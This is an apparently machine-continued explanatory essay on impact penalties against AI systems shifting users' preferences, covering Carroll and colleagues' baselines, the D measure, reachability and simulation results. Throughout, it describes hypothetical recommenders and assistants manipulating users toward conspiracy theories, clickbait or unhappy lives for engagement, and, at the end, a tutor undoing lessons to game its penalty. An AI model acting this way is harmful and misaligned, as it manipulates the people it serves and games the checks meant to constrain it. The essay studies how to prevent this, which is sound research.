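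Let a be the score that ambitious Derek gives to a step spent as a poet and b the score he gives to a step spent otherwise. We assume only that a is greater than b. Ignoring the time it takes to get him started, H steps of poetry score aH under the initial-reward objective and H steps of his present life score bH. The assistant therefore makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him to remain one. Its gain is (a − b)H, so a longer horizon strengthens the incentive. Unhappy Derek, who lives this life, scores it at −10H. The assistant would do the same if he scored it at −1,000H, because the objective does not include his scores.

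Carroll and colleagues give a second example, which they admit is less plausible. A man always drinks one unit of water a day less than he aims for. He wants to drink two units, so he drinks one, and he scores this shortfall at −1. An AI system can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, the amount he originally wanted, which scores a perfect 0 by his initial preferences. By his new preferences, the same day scores −5, because he still misses his target and is now anxious about it as well.

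In both cases, the person can reach the situation his initial preferences rate most highly only if his preferences change. A distance penalty would count against that change. If the assistant's reward were ambitious Derek's score minus λ for every step on which his preferences had shifted, the assistant would leave him alone whenever λ exceeded a − b. The distance in the 2022 paper doesn't provide this protection at full weight, because it reduces to the initial-reward objective.

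One could reply that the assistant is right. Derek wanted to be a poet more than he wanted to be happy, and people often admire those who suffer for a vocation. Carroll and colleagues call the outcome undesirable because the assistant leads Derek into constant dissatisfaction for the sake of a goal he no longer has, though they say readers may disagree. They also compare the initial-reward objective with what Parfit calls the present-aim theory, under which a person should act on his present aims without giving special weight to his future ones. That theory lets Derek quit once his aims change, but an assistant with a fixed model of his ambition does not, so the comparison works best if the assistant keeps updating that model.

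Carroll and colleagues worked out what such an assistant would do if it replanned at every step using the person's preferences at that moment. Their clickbait example appears again in the last row below.

| Person at the start | Preferences frozen at the start | Preferences updated at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Influenced Bob | Keeps showing conspiracy theories | Keeps showing conspiracy theories |
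| Ambitious Derek | Keeps him a poet | Stops once he dislikes the life |
| Trusting news reader | Always serves clickbait | Switches to news once she is disillusioned |

Updating helps people who come to regret what the system did, but it doesn't help influenced Bob, who approves. This is a serious limit, since a system that sought approval would tend to produce people like Bob. Even Derek is helped only after he has become unhappy. If leaving poetry then revived his ambition, the assistant would start encouraging him again.

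In the news reader example, planning further ahead stops the clickbait when her current preferences set the score, but not when her initial preferences do. Her disillusionment then never lowers the score, so the recommender serves clickbait however far ahead it plans.

### Where the initial baseline is good enough

Initial preferences, u_0, are an attractive baseline because a designer can observe them, or at least estimate them from what a person says and does before the system acts. Unlike every inaction baseline, u_0 does not require the designer to decide what doing nothing means and predict what would have happened in that case. This system also cannot have influenced u_0, though an earlier one might have.

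The main objection to the initial baseline is much weaker for short interactions. If the music service's episode ended after four steps, the listener's friends would not yet have influenced her, so the service would have caused any movement away from u_0. Similarly, a person would change little on their own during the ten minutes an assistant spends helping them book a flight, so the initial and natural baselines would be nearly the same.

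But most systems that people worry about interact with the same user day after day. If the designer keeps the first day's record, interference becomes a problem again as the months pass. If the designer takes a new record before each session, the system is penalized for a shift only in the session where it happens, because the shift then becomes part of the next baseline. A recommender could then move someone's preferences a long way in small steps, each penalized only once, much as an agent can under the stepwise baseline.

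Initial preferences are safer as a measure than as a training target, because a recommender that never trains on the measure has no incentive to keep users' preferences from changing. In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained for the long run scored 7.49 on engagement, while one that aimed only at the next click scored 5.71. The order reversed when they were scored by users' initial preferences, with −0.08 for the long-run recommender and 1.99 for the other. A long-run recommender whose training also gave weight to initial and natural preferences scored 6.21 on this second measure. The simulated users' tastes would have drifted somewhat under any recommender. A low score on initial preferences therefore shows that users have moved away from what they first wanted, but not whether the recommender caused the change.

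## What does it mean for preferences to change naturally?

A designer can tell whether a recommender changed someone's preferences only by comparing the change with what would have happened anyway. With this natural preference shift as the baseline, the penalty no longer favors keeping the music service's listener away from jazz. Her friends would have interested her in jazz without the service, so letting her discover it adds no penalty and earns the full 100. If the service buries jazz under extra pop, her taste departs from the baseline on 16 steps, and the service's total falls from 97 to 65. But the designer first has to define what would have happened anyway, and researchers have defined it in different ways.

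### From an all-knowing user to a no-op

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues imagined an ideal "omniscient" user who has direct access to all content, can take all of it in and fully controls how her preferences develop. A real user sees only a slate, the short list of items that the recommender has picked, and the selection may be biased. Since nobody can collect data from omniscient users, they substituted a user who receives random slates. Each slate has the same mix of subjects as the whole catalogue, whatever she clicked before. They defined a user's natural preferences as the ones she would have after using this random recommender.

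A random feed is only a partial stand-in for the ideal, because it takes control away from the recommender without giving it to the user. If jazz makes up 1% of the catalogue, an omniscient user who is curious about jazz can listen to all of it, while a user of the random feed gets about one jazz item in a hundred, however curious she is.

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues replaced the random feed with a policy that always takes a no-op. They write θ_t for the person's cognitive state at step t and define her natural evolution as a probability distribution over whole sequences of states:

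P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

A policy influences a person if it produces a different distribution over how her preferences develop than doing nothing would. Suppose a student has a 30% chance of becoming a vegetarian this year if a recipe app does nothing. If the app raises that chance to 40%, it has influenced her even if she keeps eating meat. She could also become a vegetarian without being influenced, if the app left all the probabilities unchanged. The distribution includes when her preferences change, so an app that only made the change come a month earlier would also have influenced her.

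By this definition, a random recommender can influence people. Carroll and colleagues discuss a system that is rewarded only for acting unpredictably, so its best policy is to choose at random. They say that if random choices happen to move a person away from her natural evolution, the objective creates an influence incentive, even though the system gains nothing from the change. A random feed, which represented "no influence" in 2022, could therefore count as an influence under the 2024 definition.

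Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer three further ways to fill in natural preferences. They treat preferences as "delicate state", a part of the environment that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Their aim is to train agents that have no incentive to control it, and for this they need an estimate of how it would have evolved by default:

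- Trusted policy: the designer picks a default policy and simulates how preferences would change under it.
- Assumed rule: the designer writes down how preferences tend to change by themselves.
- Fixed state: the designer holds preferences constant.

They consider the trusted policy the most principled option and the other two rougher substitutes for when a designer can't simulate the whole system. In their simulated recommender, the trusted policy picked article types at random, and the fixed state was each user's initial preferences. The assumed rule slightly strengthened each user's preference for their favourite type of article at every step. Under that rule, a slow narrowing of taste counts as natural, so a recommender that narrowed users' tastes at the same speed would match the baseline.

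Farquhar and colleagues add a condition that applies to all three. The baseline must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the agent is choosing. Otherwise the agent could gain by changing the baseline.

### Counting from first contact or from the present

These definitions leave open when the natural change starts. A designer who measures it from the moment the person first met the system is using an inaction baseline, while one who restarts at every step from the person's current preferences is using a stepwise inaction baseline.

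| Preferences used for comparison | Baseline in impact measures |
|---|---|
| Those she had at first contact | Starting state |
| Those she would have now if the system had never acted | Inaction |
| Those she would have now if the system had skipped its latest action | Stepwise inaction |

The two inaction baselines produce the same penalty in the original version of Bob's example. Bob returns to his natural state as soon as the system does nothing, so both baselines contain natural Bob at every step. The penalties differ if Bob, once converted, remains a conspiracy theorist for good. Every step he spends in that state is then a deviation from the baseline that starts at first contact. If the baseline starts at the present instead, only his conversion is a deviation, because after that he would stay a conspiracy theorist even if the system left him alone.

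With the same payoffs as before, λ has to exceed these values to keep the system from influencing him:

| | Over 3 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bob recovers when left alone (either baseline) | 35 | 78 |
| Bob never recovers, counted from first contact | 35 | 78 |
| Bob never recovers, counted from the present | 70 | 700 |

In the last row, a single penalty has to outweigh everything the system will ever gain from influenced Bob, so no fixed λ works for every horizon. The stepwise baseline is therefore weakest against lasting changes, which a designer would most want to prevent. If its forecast extended far enough ahead, an inaction rollout would bring the last row back to 35 and 78 by penalizing all the later steps at the moment of conversion.

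Farquhar and colleagues formally define only baselines that start from the present state, though they also suggest using initial preferences as the fixed state. They criticise an earlier method by David Krueger and co-authors, which moves learning systems between parallel environments. They think this method does poorly over many steps because the environments drift apart after the start instead of updating to match the situation at each new decision.

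An appendix to the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues draws the same distinction in other words. Suppose a designer has a record of a user's activity on an old recommender. A "future" estimate predicts how the user's preferences would change if a different recommender took over now. A "counterfactual" estimate predicts what those preferences would have been if the other recommender had served the user from the first visit. When the other recommender is the random feed, the counterfactual estimate gives an inaction baseline, and the future estimate gives natural change from the present. The future estimate becomes a stepwise baseline if the designer makes a new one at every step.

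Suppose the old recommender raised the share of a reader's interest that goes to sensational news from 20% to 70%. A random feed would have left the share at 20%, but switching to one now would not bring it back down from 70%. The counterfactual baseline is therefore 20%, and the future baseline is 70%. Under the future baseline, a new recommender is not penalized for keeping her at 70% but is penalized if it helps her return to 20%, because the old recommender's influence now counts as natural.

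Carroll and colleagues warn that predictions of this kind miss some unwanted effects because earlier recommenders may already have pushed users to extremes. They say that training with a penalty requires counterfactual predictions. This commits them to an inaction baseline, which carries a risk of offsetting.

Even a counterfactual estimate goes back only to the user's first visit. A simulated episode has an obvious first step, but a person already has preferences when she opens an account. If a rival service had already moved the reader to 70%, the estimate of her natural preferences on the new service would start at 70%.

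### Is a random feed neutral?

Simulated users change under random feeds as well. Carroll and colleagues represented tastes as directions on a circle, with users starting around 130°. Under the random feed they drifted towards 80°, while a recommender trained for long-run engagement drove them towards 270°. Farquhar and colleagues assumed that people become more interested in whatever they see, and in their simulation even a random recommender caused some drift. These results show that randomness alone doesn't make a feed harmless, but we can't infer from them how much a random feed would change real people, because both follow from the researchers' assumptions.

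A random feed can also shift preferences towards whatever is common in the catalogue. The users simulated by Carroll and colleagues expect to see each subject in proportion to the cube of its share of the latest slate, which exaggerates the common subjects. If 60% of a catalogue were about celebrities and 40% about science, a random slate would lead such a user to expect about 77% celebrities and 23% science. These users lean towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, so her tastes would then adjust to that expectation. This effect did not arise in the paper's experiments because the catalogue was evenly spread. Real catalogues are uneven, partly because people make content for the recommenders that already exist.

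These users also have to pick something from every slate. The paper calls this unrealistic and suggests adding the option to choose nothing. That option matters for the baseline because many people would soon close an app that showed them random videos and do something else. What they did instead would be closer to life without a recommender than watching random videos is.

### What counts as doing nothing?

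The no-op avoids the peculiarities of a random feed, but a recommender has to show something. Researchers have the same difficulty when they study algorithmic amplification, the extent to which a platform's ranking spreads some content more than a neutral ranking would. Carroll and colleagues list the comparisons in use: a newest-first feed, other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform at all. The newest-first feed may be the most common choice. Each comparison has its own effects. A newest-first feed, for example, gives a friend who posts ten times a day ten times as much space as one who posts once.

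The 2024 paper had to make such a choice in its clickbait example, where the recommender can show either news or clickbait. It treats news as the no-op because a feed ranked by users' votes, such as Reddit's, would show news by default, and it calls this choice "somewhat arbitrary". If clickbait were the no-op, disillusionment would count as the reader's natural state, and a recommender that kept her trust by showing her news would count as influencing her.

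For an assistant, doing nothing could mean at least three things. Suppose someone asks whether she should leave her job. If the assistant stays silent, she may think it is broken and ask again. If it refuses to answer, she may conclude that the question was improper or that the idea is dangerous. If she doesn't have this assistant at all, she might ask a friend or another company's assistant, and her views would depend on the reply. Each case gives a different natural shift, so the same answer could be a large influence compared with one and almost none compared with another.

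Silence is an especially poor default in the middle of a relationship. If someone talks to a companion chatbot every night, a stepwise baseline compares each reply with what would happen if the chatbot suddenly said nothing. The baseline then includes the distress that silence would cause, so an ordinary friendly reply counts as a large deviation.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the no-op is hard to define in practice but still find it useful for theory. They say designers should be more cautious about influence where the no-op is especially hard to define. This is reasonable advice, but it doesn't provide a number for calculating a penalty.

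### A world without the system

The more people use a system, the harder it is to predict what would happen without it. Suppose the listener's friends also discovered jazz through the music service. If the no-op switches the service off only for her, her friends still introduce her to jazz, and her new taste counts as natural. If it switches the service off for everyone, her friends never hear jazz, and her taste counts as an effect of the service. An experiment can measure the effect of taking one person off a platform, but to estimate the effect of removing it for everyone, the designer would also have to predict what her friends would have listened to, what people would have talked about and which other services would have developed instead.

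Comparing a product with its competitors makes the estimate easier but can hide the product's influence. If ten similar apps all make their users angrier about politics, each one looks harmless when its designer assumes that its users would otherwise have used one of the other nine. Where most people already use AI assistants, someone who didn't use a particular assistant would probably use another one, so no company's penalty would count the effect of a habit that all assistants share.

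Natural change can also be bad for the person. Suppose a man's friends are drawing him into gambling, and left alone he would want to gamble from step 5 of 20 onward. If an assistant talks him out of it, his preferences differ from the baseline on 16 steps, and the assistant's penalty is 32 when λ is 2. The music service gets the same penalty for burying jazz, because the formula penalizes departures from the baseline whether or not the lost taste was worth having. Carroll and colleagues say that a designer who relies on the natural evolution of preferences gives up trying to improve on it.

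### What people expected the system to do

One participant in an online exchange about an AI alignment podcast from the Future of Life Institute (2020) argued for a different baseline, one that depends on whose impact is being measured. Suppose one passenger on a crowded bus steps on your foot and another steals your wallet. A comparison with your state before boarding counts both harms. To isolate the first passenger's effect on you, you would instead compare what happened with a ride on which that passenger did nothing and the thief still took your wallet.

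Another participant objected that this fails in traffic. If doing nothing means other drivers fall unconscious at the wheel, then every driver who stays awake has a huge impact on you by not causing a crash. If it means they never left home, the roads in the baseline are empty, and ordinary traffic has a large impact because it slows you down. The proposed alternative was to compare what people do with what you expected them to do. Normal driving then has almost no impact, while a driver passing out has a large impact.

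This baseline gives a sensible result for the companion chatbot. The user expects its usual replies, so an ordinary reply is not a deviation, while sudden silence is a large one. The designer would still have to work out how the user's preferences would change if the chatbot behaved as expected. In effect, this is the trusted policy of Farquhar and colleagues, taken from the user's expectations.

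The first participant replied that an expectation is also a counterfactual, and that it requires a lot of information from the person, who may not even have a definite expectation. People are often surprised by what someone does, yet feel that they should have seen it coming. The proposer agreed that there was no clear way to turn the idea into code. The idea was meant to explain what people find impactful, and the proposer had no firm view on whether it would work as a penalty.

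A baseline of people's expectations has another weakness when used to penalize preference shifts, because people get used to things. Someone whose feed has made her angry for years expects that to continue, so another year of anger counts as no impact. A system could also change her expectations gradually and then act on the new ones without a penalty. Using only expectations formed before the system's first action would meet the condition that the baseline must not depend on the system's choices, but a new user may hardly know what to expect.

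### Why natural preferences can still reward influence

A designer who has settled on a no-op can also use natural preferences directly to score what the system does. Carroll and colleagues analyse this as the natural shifts objective:

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t)

At each step, this objective averages the scores the person would have given if the system had never acted, weighted by how likely she was to be in each state. At full weight, the 2022 distance penalty reduces to the same objective, by the same cancellation as with initial preferences.

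The objective avoids reward lock-in for Bob. If he is a conspiracy theorist at the start but would recover if left alone, influenced Bob's scores count only for the first step. The best policy is to show him conspiracy theories once, for a reward of 100, and then leave him alone, for 10 per step.

In other cases, the natural person's preferences set the score, but only the actual person experiences the consequences. If left alone, the would-be poet would have kept his ambition and the news reader would have kept her trust, so both fare as badly as they did when their initial preferences set the score. In both cases, the change in preferences is a side effect of what the natural preferences favour, and the system gains nothing from the change itself.

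The choice of no-op can reverse the result. If the default were to serve clickbait, the natural reader would be disillusioned and prefer news from the second step onwards. The recommender would then serve clickbait once and news from then on. A worse default would lead to better recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that preferences deserve trust because they are natural.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter rule, which lets the system maximize the person's current scores only with policies that leave the distribution of her preferences exactly as it would have been. Under this rule, the system leaves the would-be poet alone and shows the reader news. The no-op is the best policy in all five of the paper's worked examples, if news counts as the no-op for the reader, so the personal trainer never encourages Diana to exercise.

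## How is the size of a shift measured, and did the penalty work in simulation?

Besides a baseline, a penalty needs a deviation measure. For preferences, the obvious one is the distance between the user's actual list of numbers and the baseline list. Carroll and colleagues instead use the difference in engagement already described for initial preferences. For any safe shift, the total is

D = Σ_t E[x_t·u_t − x_t·u_t^safe]

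Here x_t is the item she picks at step t, and u_t^safe is the list of preferences the baseline gives for that step. E is an average over chance, because users choose partly at random. If the baseline is her initial preferences, u_t^safe is always u_0.

Suppose a recommender turns a sports fan into someone who reads only about politics. She now values an election article at 1, but as a sports fan she would have valued it at 0, so the article adds 1 to D. D has the same unit as engagement. If the designer used a distance between lists instead, they would have to decide how much engagement a unit of distance is worth.

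### The penalty as a weighted sum

Carroll and colleagues subtract two of these penalties, one for each of their baselines. Let ν1 be the weight on departures from initial preferences, ν2 the weight on departures from natural preferences, and u_t^nat the natural preferences at step t. The recommender's objective at each step is then

x_t·u_t − ν1(x_t·u_t − x_t·u_0) − ν2(x_t·u_t − x_t·u_t^nat),

and collecting the terms gives

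(1 − ν1 − ν2) x_t·u_t + ν1 x_t·u_0 + ν2 x_t·u_t^nat.

So the penalized recommender maximizes a weighted sum of three engagement scores for the same items: by current, initial and natural preferences. In the experiments all three had equal weight, which corresponds to ν1 = ν2 = 1/3. Carroll and colleagues describe the mixture as a way of hedging their bets about what a preference change costs. (The pseudocode in their appendix adds D to the reward. This looks like a slip, since the text subtracts it and adding it would reward the shifts.)

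The weights ν1 and ν2 also need to add up to no more than 1. Otherwise, the weight on current engagement becomes negative, and the recommender scores higher when the user dislikes what she picks. Suppose both weights are 1 and a sports fan's initial and natural preferences are both for sport. Showing her sport without changing her preferences scores −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. Making her hate sport, so that she values it at −1, and then filling her feed with it would score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

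The usual procedure of starting with a heavy penalty and then lowering it is therefore unsafe with D, because too heavy a penalty gives the recommender an incentive to change people.

### Shifts that D misses

Carroll and colleagues call D a distance, but it can be zero for a large shift, and it can be negative. On the circle that they use for preferences and items, an item's value is the cosine of the angle between the two. Put sport at 0° and politics at 90°. The fan's preferences have moved by 90°, yet D depends on what she reads afterwards:

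| Article she picks | Value by actual preferences (90°) | Value by safe preferences (0°) | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| An election (90°) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Public money for a stadium (45°) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| A football match (0°) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Because x·u − x·u^safe equals x·(u − u^safe), D measures only the part of a preference shift that lies in the direction of the items the user picks. A recommender could make a user hostile to a group of people, and D would stay at zero as long as her feed never mentioned that group.

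Shifts that earn a recommender nothing can still happen as by-products, as with the would-be poet, and the damage to the user doesn't depend on whether anyone profited. This weakens one defence of D, which is that a recommender has little incentive to cause such shifts. D's negative values are also a problem because they let one step cancel another in the total, which matters for offsetting.

A possible repair comes from a general formula by Krakovna and colleagues that covers both relative reachability and attainable utility. The designer lists some sources of value and calculates the difference in how much of each is available between the actual state and the baseline state. The designer then applies a function to each difference, which either ignores gains or counts gains and losses alike, and adds up the results. D has the same form, with the picked items as the sources of value, except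 that it keeps the sign of each difference.

Suppose the designer used every item in the catalogue, not just the ones the sports fan picked, and ignored whether each change was a gain or a loss. If the catalogue were spread evenly around the circle, her shift would then average about 0.90, whatever she read. If the measure counted only losses, a music service that added jazz to a listener's tastes would incur no penalty unless she came to like something else less. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace D, but they tested only D.

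### Distances between preferences

Kanwal and Tran measure a shift with a plain distance, which depends on how the designer represents preferences. For lists of numbers, they suggest adding up the differences between entries or taking the straight-line distance. Under the straight-line distance, the sports fan's shift is √2, about 1.41, regardless of what she reads.

If the model represents preferences as probabilities of making various choices, two suggested measures of a shift are the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the probabilities option by option and ignores how similar the options are. A reader who switches entirely from one centrist newspaper to another gets the same score as one who switches from a centrist newspaper to an extremist one. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the probability has to be moved, so the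 switch to the extremist paper counts for more, provided the designer has first decided how far apart the papers are.

When nobody can observe the preferences directly, Kanwal and Tran would compare what the person would choose from the same set of options under each policy. This comparison is easier to check than a distance between unobserved preference lists, but it covers only those options.

Their formula also misses some shifts, because it averages the preferences before measuring the distance. Suppose a reader would stay in the political centre if left alone, at 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. A recommender pushes her to one end or the other with equal probability. Her expected position is still 0, so the distance is 0, although she is certain to become an extremist. Measuring the distance in each possible future and then averaging would give 1.

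*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) rewards a recommender at each step by p_t·p_0, the match between the user's current and initial preferences. When both preference vectors have length 1, this equals 1 minus half the squared distance between them. The reward has no term for engagement, so the recommender's only objective is to keep the user's preferences as they were at the start.

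Even keeping her preferences where they started takes active work by the recommender. Showing her an item identical to her initial preferences would do it, but the catalogue may not contain one. The paper proves that if the recommender keeps showing any other single item, its total shortfall grows at least in proportion to time. Choosing at random between suitable items does much better, because their effects on her preferences can roughly cancel out.

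A plain distance measure counts every shift the model can represent, including harmless ones. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) criticizes earlier work for equating manipulation with "any significant change in preference", which confuses manipulation with influence in general. Likewise, a large distance means that the person has changed a lot, but a designer who wants to penalize manipulation needs further reason to think the change was manipulative.

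### Penalizing only what a person cannot undo

Another approach would not penalize changes that the person could reverse. The undiscounted versions of relative reachability and plain unreachability already do this for vases and boxes. To adapt them, let R(u; v) measure how easily a person with preferences u could come to have preferences v. The penalty would then be zero for a passing enthusiasm for jazz but might be large for an addiction.

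In the original example, Bob's conversion is reversible, so undiscounted unreachability gives a penalty of 0 and the system shows him conspiracy theories forever. Discounting helps very little. At 0.99 per step, one of the settings that Krakovna and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.01 before scaling, because natural Bob is only one step away. To protect Bob over every horizon, λ would have to be at least 9,000 instead of 90.

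But Bob can recover only if the system stops, and it never does. In an impact measure, reachability concerns what the agent could bring about. This makes sense for a vase or a box, since the agent would be the one to restore it. For a person, reachability should concern what she could return to on her own while the system continues as it is. Bob can't recover under that condition, so the penalty applies.

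If Bob never recovers once converted, unreachability is 1 and λ again needs to be only 90. Relative reachability averages over all states. Bob has two states and can no longer reach one of them, so the measure is ½ and λ has to be 180.

A measure of what Bob could do would also record no loss if influenced Bob were able to stop watching but didn't want to. With people, the change itself often removes the desire to reverse it, a problem that doesn't arise with boxes.

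In a related proposal, Kanwal and Tran say a system unsure of what someone wants should avoid narrowing her "evaluative or epistemic flexibility". They would build on empowerment, a measure of how much control someone has over what happens next, but they give no formula for applying it to preferences. Krakovna and colleagues had already found a weakness in penalizing lost empowerment. Empowerment can stay the same when one set of options replaces another, so an agent could swap the sushi on the belt for a vase and incur no penalty. A recommender could likewise close off some of a person's possible tastes and open up others without penalty.

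Nobody appears to have trained a recommender with a reachability penalty on preferences. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that computing reachability between every pair of states is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld. They suggest using a sample of representative states and learning from people which states matter most. Carroll and colleagues' circular simulation has only 36 preference directions, so a first test there looks feasible.

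Researchers have used related measures to audit recommenders. *Recommendations and User Agency* (2019) examines which items a user could get the system to recommend by changing her ratings, and how large those changes would have to be. The paper's bound on the effort is high for users in isolated niches, far from most items. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) distinguishes what a user can change by editing her past ratings from what she can change by rating future recommendations however she likes while the system responds. Both papers measure control over what the system shows, but someone with full control of her feed may still be unable to recover an old interest.

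*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) comes closer to measuring preferences. It uses Barrier-to-Exit, a measure Rakova and Chowdhury proposed in 2019, which estimates how much effort a user must make to show a system that her tastes have changed. For each category of book, Rystrøm used a user's ratings to compute a score, and also computed a normal range for that score. When the score went from above the range to below it, the barrier was the sum of the scores recorded in between.

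Rystrøm applied the measure to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 and found that the barrier grew by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over the period. The evidence that Amazon's recommender caused this is weak, because ratings are only a small part of what the recommender uses and the analysis covers about 50,000 very active users out of some 15 million. The measure can be calculated only for people whose ratings changed, so anyone who faced a barrier too high to cross is missing from the data. This makes the measure hard to use as a penalty, since a recommender that stopped everyone from changing would leave no barriers to measure.

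### How the simulation worked

Carroll and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. Initial preferences clustered around 130° on the circle, with a standard deviation of 20°. At each step the recommender chose one of six slates, each concentrated on a different part of the circle, and the user picked an item from it. Trajectories lasted ten steps and each item was worth at most 1, so the maximum engagement score was 10.

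The researchers built an incentive for manipulation into the simulation by making how reliably users pick what they like depend on their preferences. The chance of picking an item is proportional to its share of the slate times e^(β x·u), where β is 1 for preferences at 80° and 4 at 270°. When two items are equally common, a user at 80° is about 2.7 times as likely to pick one that exactly matches her taste as one at right angles to it. At 270° she is about 55 times as likely.

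With an evenly mixed feed, average engagement is therefore about 0.45 per step for users at 80° and 0.86 for users at 270°. Both places attract users. Under the random feed they drift to the nearer one, at 80°, but a recommender that can move them to 270° gets users who engage nearly twice as much.

The researchers trained four recommenders with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Two optimized for the long run and two for only the current step, and one of each kind had the penalty. In the main experiment, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and the researchers computed the penalty from the true rules by which those users' preferences changed, which no company could do with real people. These conditions favor the penalty as much as possible, since any failure would come from the penalty itself and not from a poor model of the users. Each training run took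 less than half an hour on a laptop.

### What the penalty achieved

The results below are averages over 1,000 trajectories. The first three columns of figures show how the same picked items score under three different sets of preferences. The last two give D, the current score minus the initial or natural score. The sums are the paper's own and differ slightly from the totals of the rounded figures.

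| Recommender | Current | Initial | Natural | Sum | D from initial | D from natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current step only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Long run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Current step only, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 | 2.59 | 3.10 |
| Long run, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

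The items users picked from the unpenalized long-run recommender had slightly negative value under the users' natural preferences. With the penalty, the long-run recommender chose items that had positive value by all three standards. The paper's plots also show that the penalized recommender's users stayed closer to their initial and natural preferences.

The penalty needed long-run planning to work well. A penalized recommender that considers only the current step can pick items that score well by all three sets of preferences now, but it doesn't account for how those items will change the user later. Carroll and colleagues call its behaviour "somewhat arbitrary". It got more current engagement than the same recommender without the penalty, 6.20 against 5.71, presumably because neither was planning for total engagement.

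Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. This is lower than the 5.71 of the simple recommender with no penalty and no long-run planning. A company whose revenue depends on engagement would probably not consider the loss small. The paper reports results only for equal weights, so it doesn't show how much protection is possible with a smaller loss of engagement.

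The value of −0.93 for D from initial preferences means that users' preferences changed, since D would have been 0 if they had stayed the same throughout. It also means that, on average, users valued the picked items less than their initial selves would have. A true distance would have been positive. With weights of 1/3, the two values of D for this recommender come to (−0.93 + 0.71)/3, or −0.07. Because the penalty is subtracted from the reward, this negative total gave the recommender a small bonus even though its users had changed.

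The measure of success is also partly circular. Carroll and colleagues trained the penalized recommenders on the sum of the three scores, then used the same sum to judge which recommender was best. By that sum, they rate the unpenalized long-run recommender 35% worse than the unpenalized recommender that considers only the current step, which they rate 40% worse than the penalized long-run recommender. The high sum of 16.05 shows that training raised the quantity it was meant to raise, but not whether users were better off. A score that played no part in training, such as a plain distance from natural preferences, would have been a stronger test, and the plots are the closest available substitute.

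Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-run recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate. That is reasonable for testing a remedy, but it makes the size of the improvement weak evidence about ordinary recommenders. The experiment also used a single group of users with similar starting preferences. The standard errors are all below 0.1, but they reflect only the spread among trajectories, not variation between training runs. When the researchers replaced the true rules with a learned model of users, the penalized recommender still performed better.

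### Later tests

These results date from 2022, and no later published experiment seems to have trained a recommender with D. Researchers have done more to measure shifts than to penalize them. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) presents Mirror, a test framework that first shows each simulated user every document one at a time, to record what she likes before any recommender can influence her. The recommenders then train on logged data and interact with the users. Mirror's two measures are the Manipulation Score, which concerns clicks on documents that users did not originally favour, and Preference Shift, which concerns lasting changes in taste.

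Across four simulated settings, two with hand-written rules and two based on data, recommenders that got more clicks also tended to manipulate more. Methods that arrange a whole list of items together learned to place a document beside similar but worse ones, which made users more likely to click on it. Recommenders that used people's recent behaviour caused larger changes in preferences. A recommender trained on data from a more manipulative one also tended to become more manipulative, so a company that trains each new system on the logs of the last could pass the problem on.

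This supports the worry behind the penalty in settings that Carroll and colleagues did not design. It doesn't test the penalty itself, though Zhu and colleagues recommend that future recommenders maximize performance within a limit on manipulation. They measure Preference Shift from the user's initial preferences, so it also counts natural change.

Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, studies a mathematical model in which users, rather than the recommender, can limit opinion drift. Some users consume content at a fixed rate, while others notice their opinions drifting and use the platform less to control it. Mollabagher compares opinion drift and user satisfaction in the two cases. Limiting drift this way requires no penalty in the recommender's objective, but users have to notice the drift while they still object to it.

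## Would a penalized system undo the changes it causes?

With an inaction baseline, a system can score higher if it changes what a person wants and then reverses the change than if it leaves the change in place. This behavior is called offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues observed it in agents that rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back. A tutor with the same incentive would teach a student what she asked to learn, collect its reward and then try to undo the lesson.

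### A lesson over five steps

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her learn to enjoy opera. Using invented numbers, say her interest starts at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and stays at its current level until something influences it. A course at step 1 raises it to 0.6 and earns the assistant a one-time reward of 5. At each of five steps, the penalty is λ times the absolute difference between her interest and the baseline, where λ is 10. At step 2, the assistant can undo the course's effect without reducing its reward, perhaps by recommending only dreary performances.

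| What the assistant does | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't teach | 0 | 0 |
| Teaches and leaves the interest alone | −15 | +1 |
| Teaches, then undoes the lesson | +1 | −3 |

Without the assistant, her interest would have stayed at 0.2. Under the inaction baseline, the new interest therefore adds a penalty of 4 at every step, or 20 in total. An assistant that reverses the change at step 2 receives that penalty only once. Under the stepwise baseline, the comparison point becomes 0.6 as soon as the course is over. Leaving the interest alone then adds no further penalty, while reversing it counts as a second change of the same size.

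Changing λ does not fix the inaction baseline. The assistant scores 5 − 2λ if it leaves the interest alone and 5 − 0.4λ if it undoes it, so undoing scores higher at every λ above zero. When λ is above 12.5, the assistant stops teaching altogether. It would leave the interest alone only if undoing it took some effort and λ were low. At a λ of 1, for example, leaving it scores 3 and undoing it scores 4.6, so the assistant would leave it alone if the effort of undoing subtracted more than 1.6 from its score. At a λ of 10, subtracting more than 1 would make undoing score below zero, but then the assistant does better not to teach at all.

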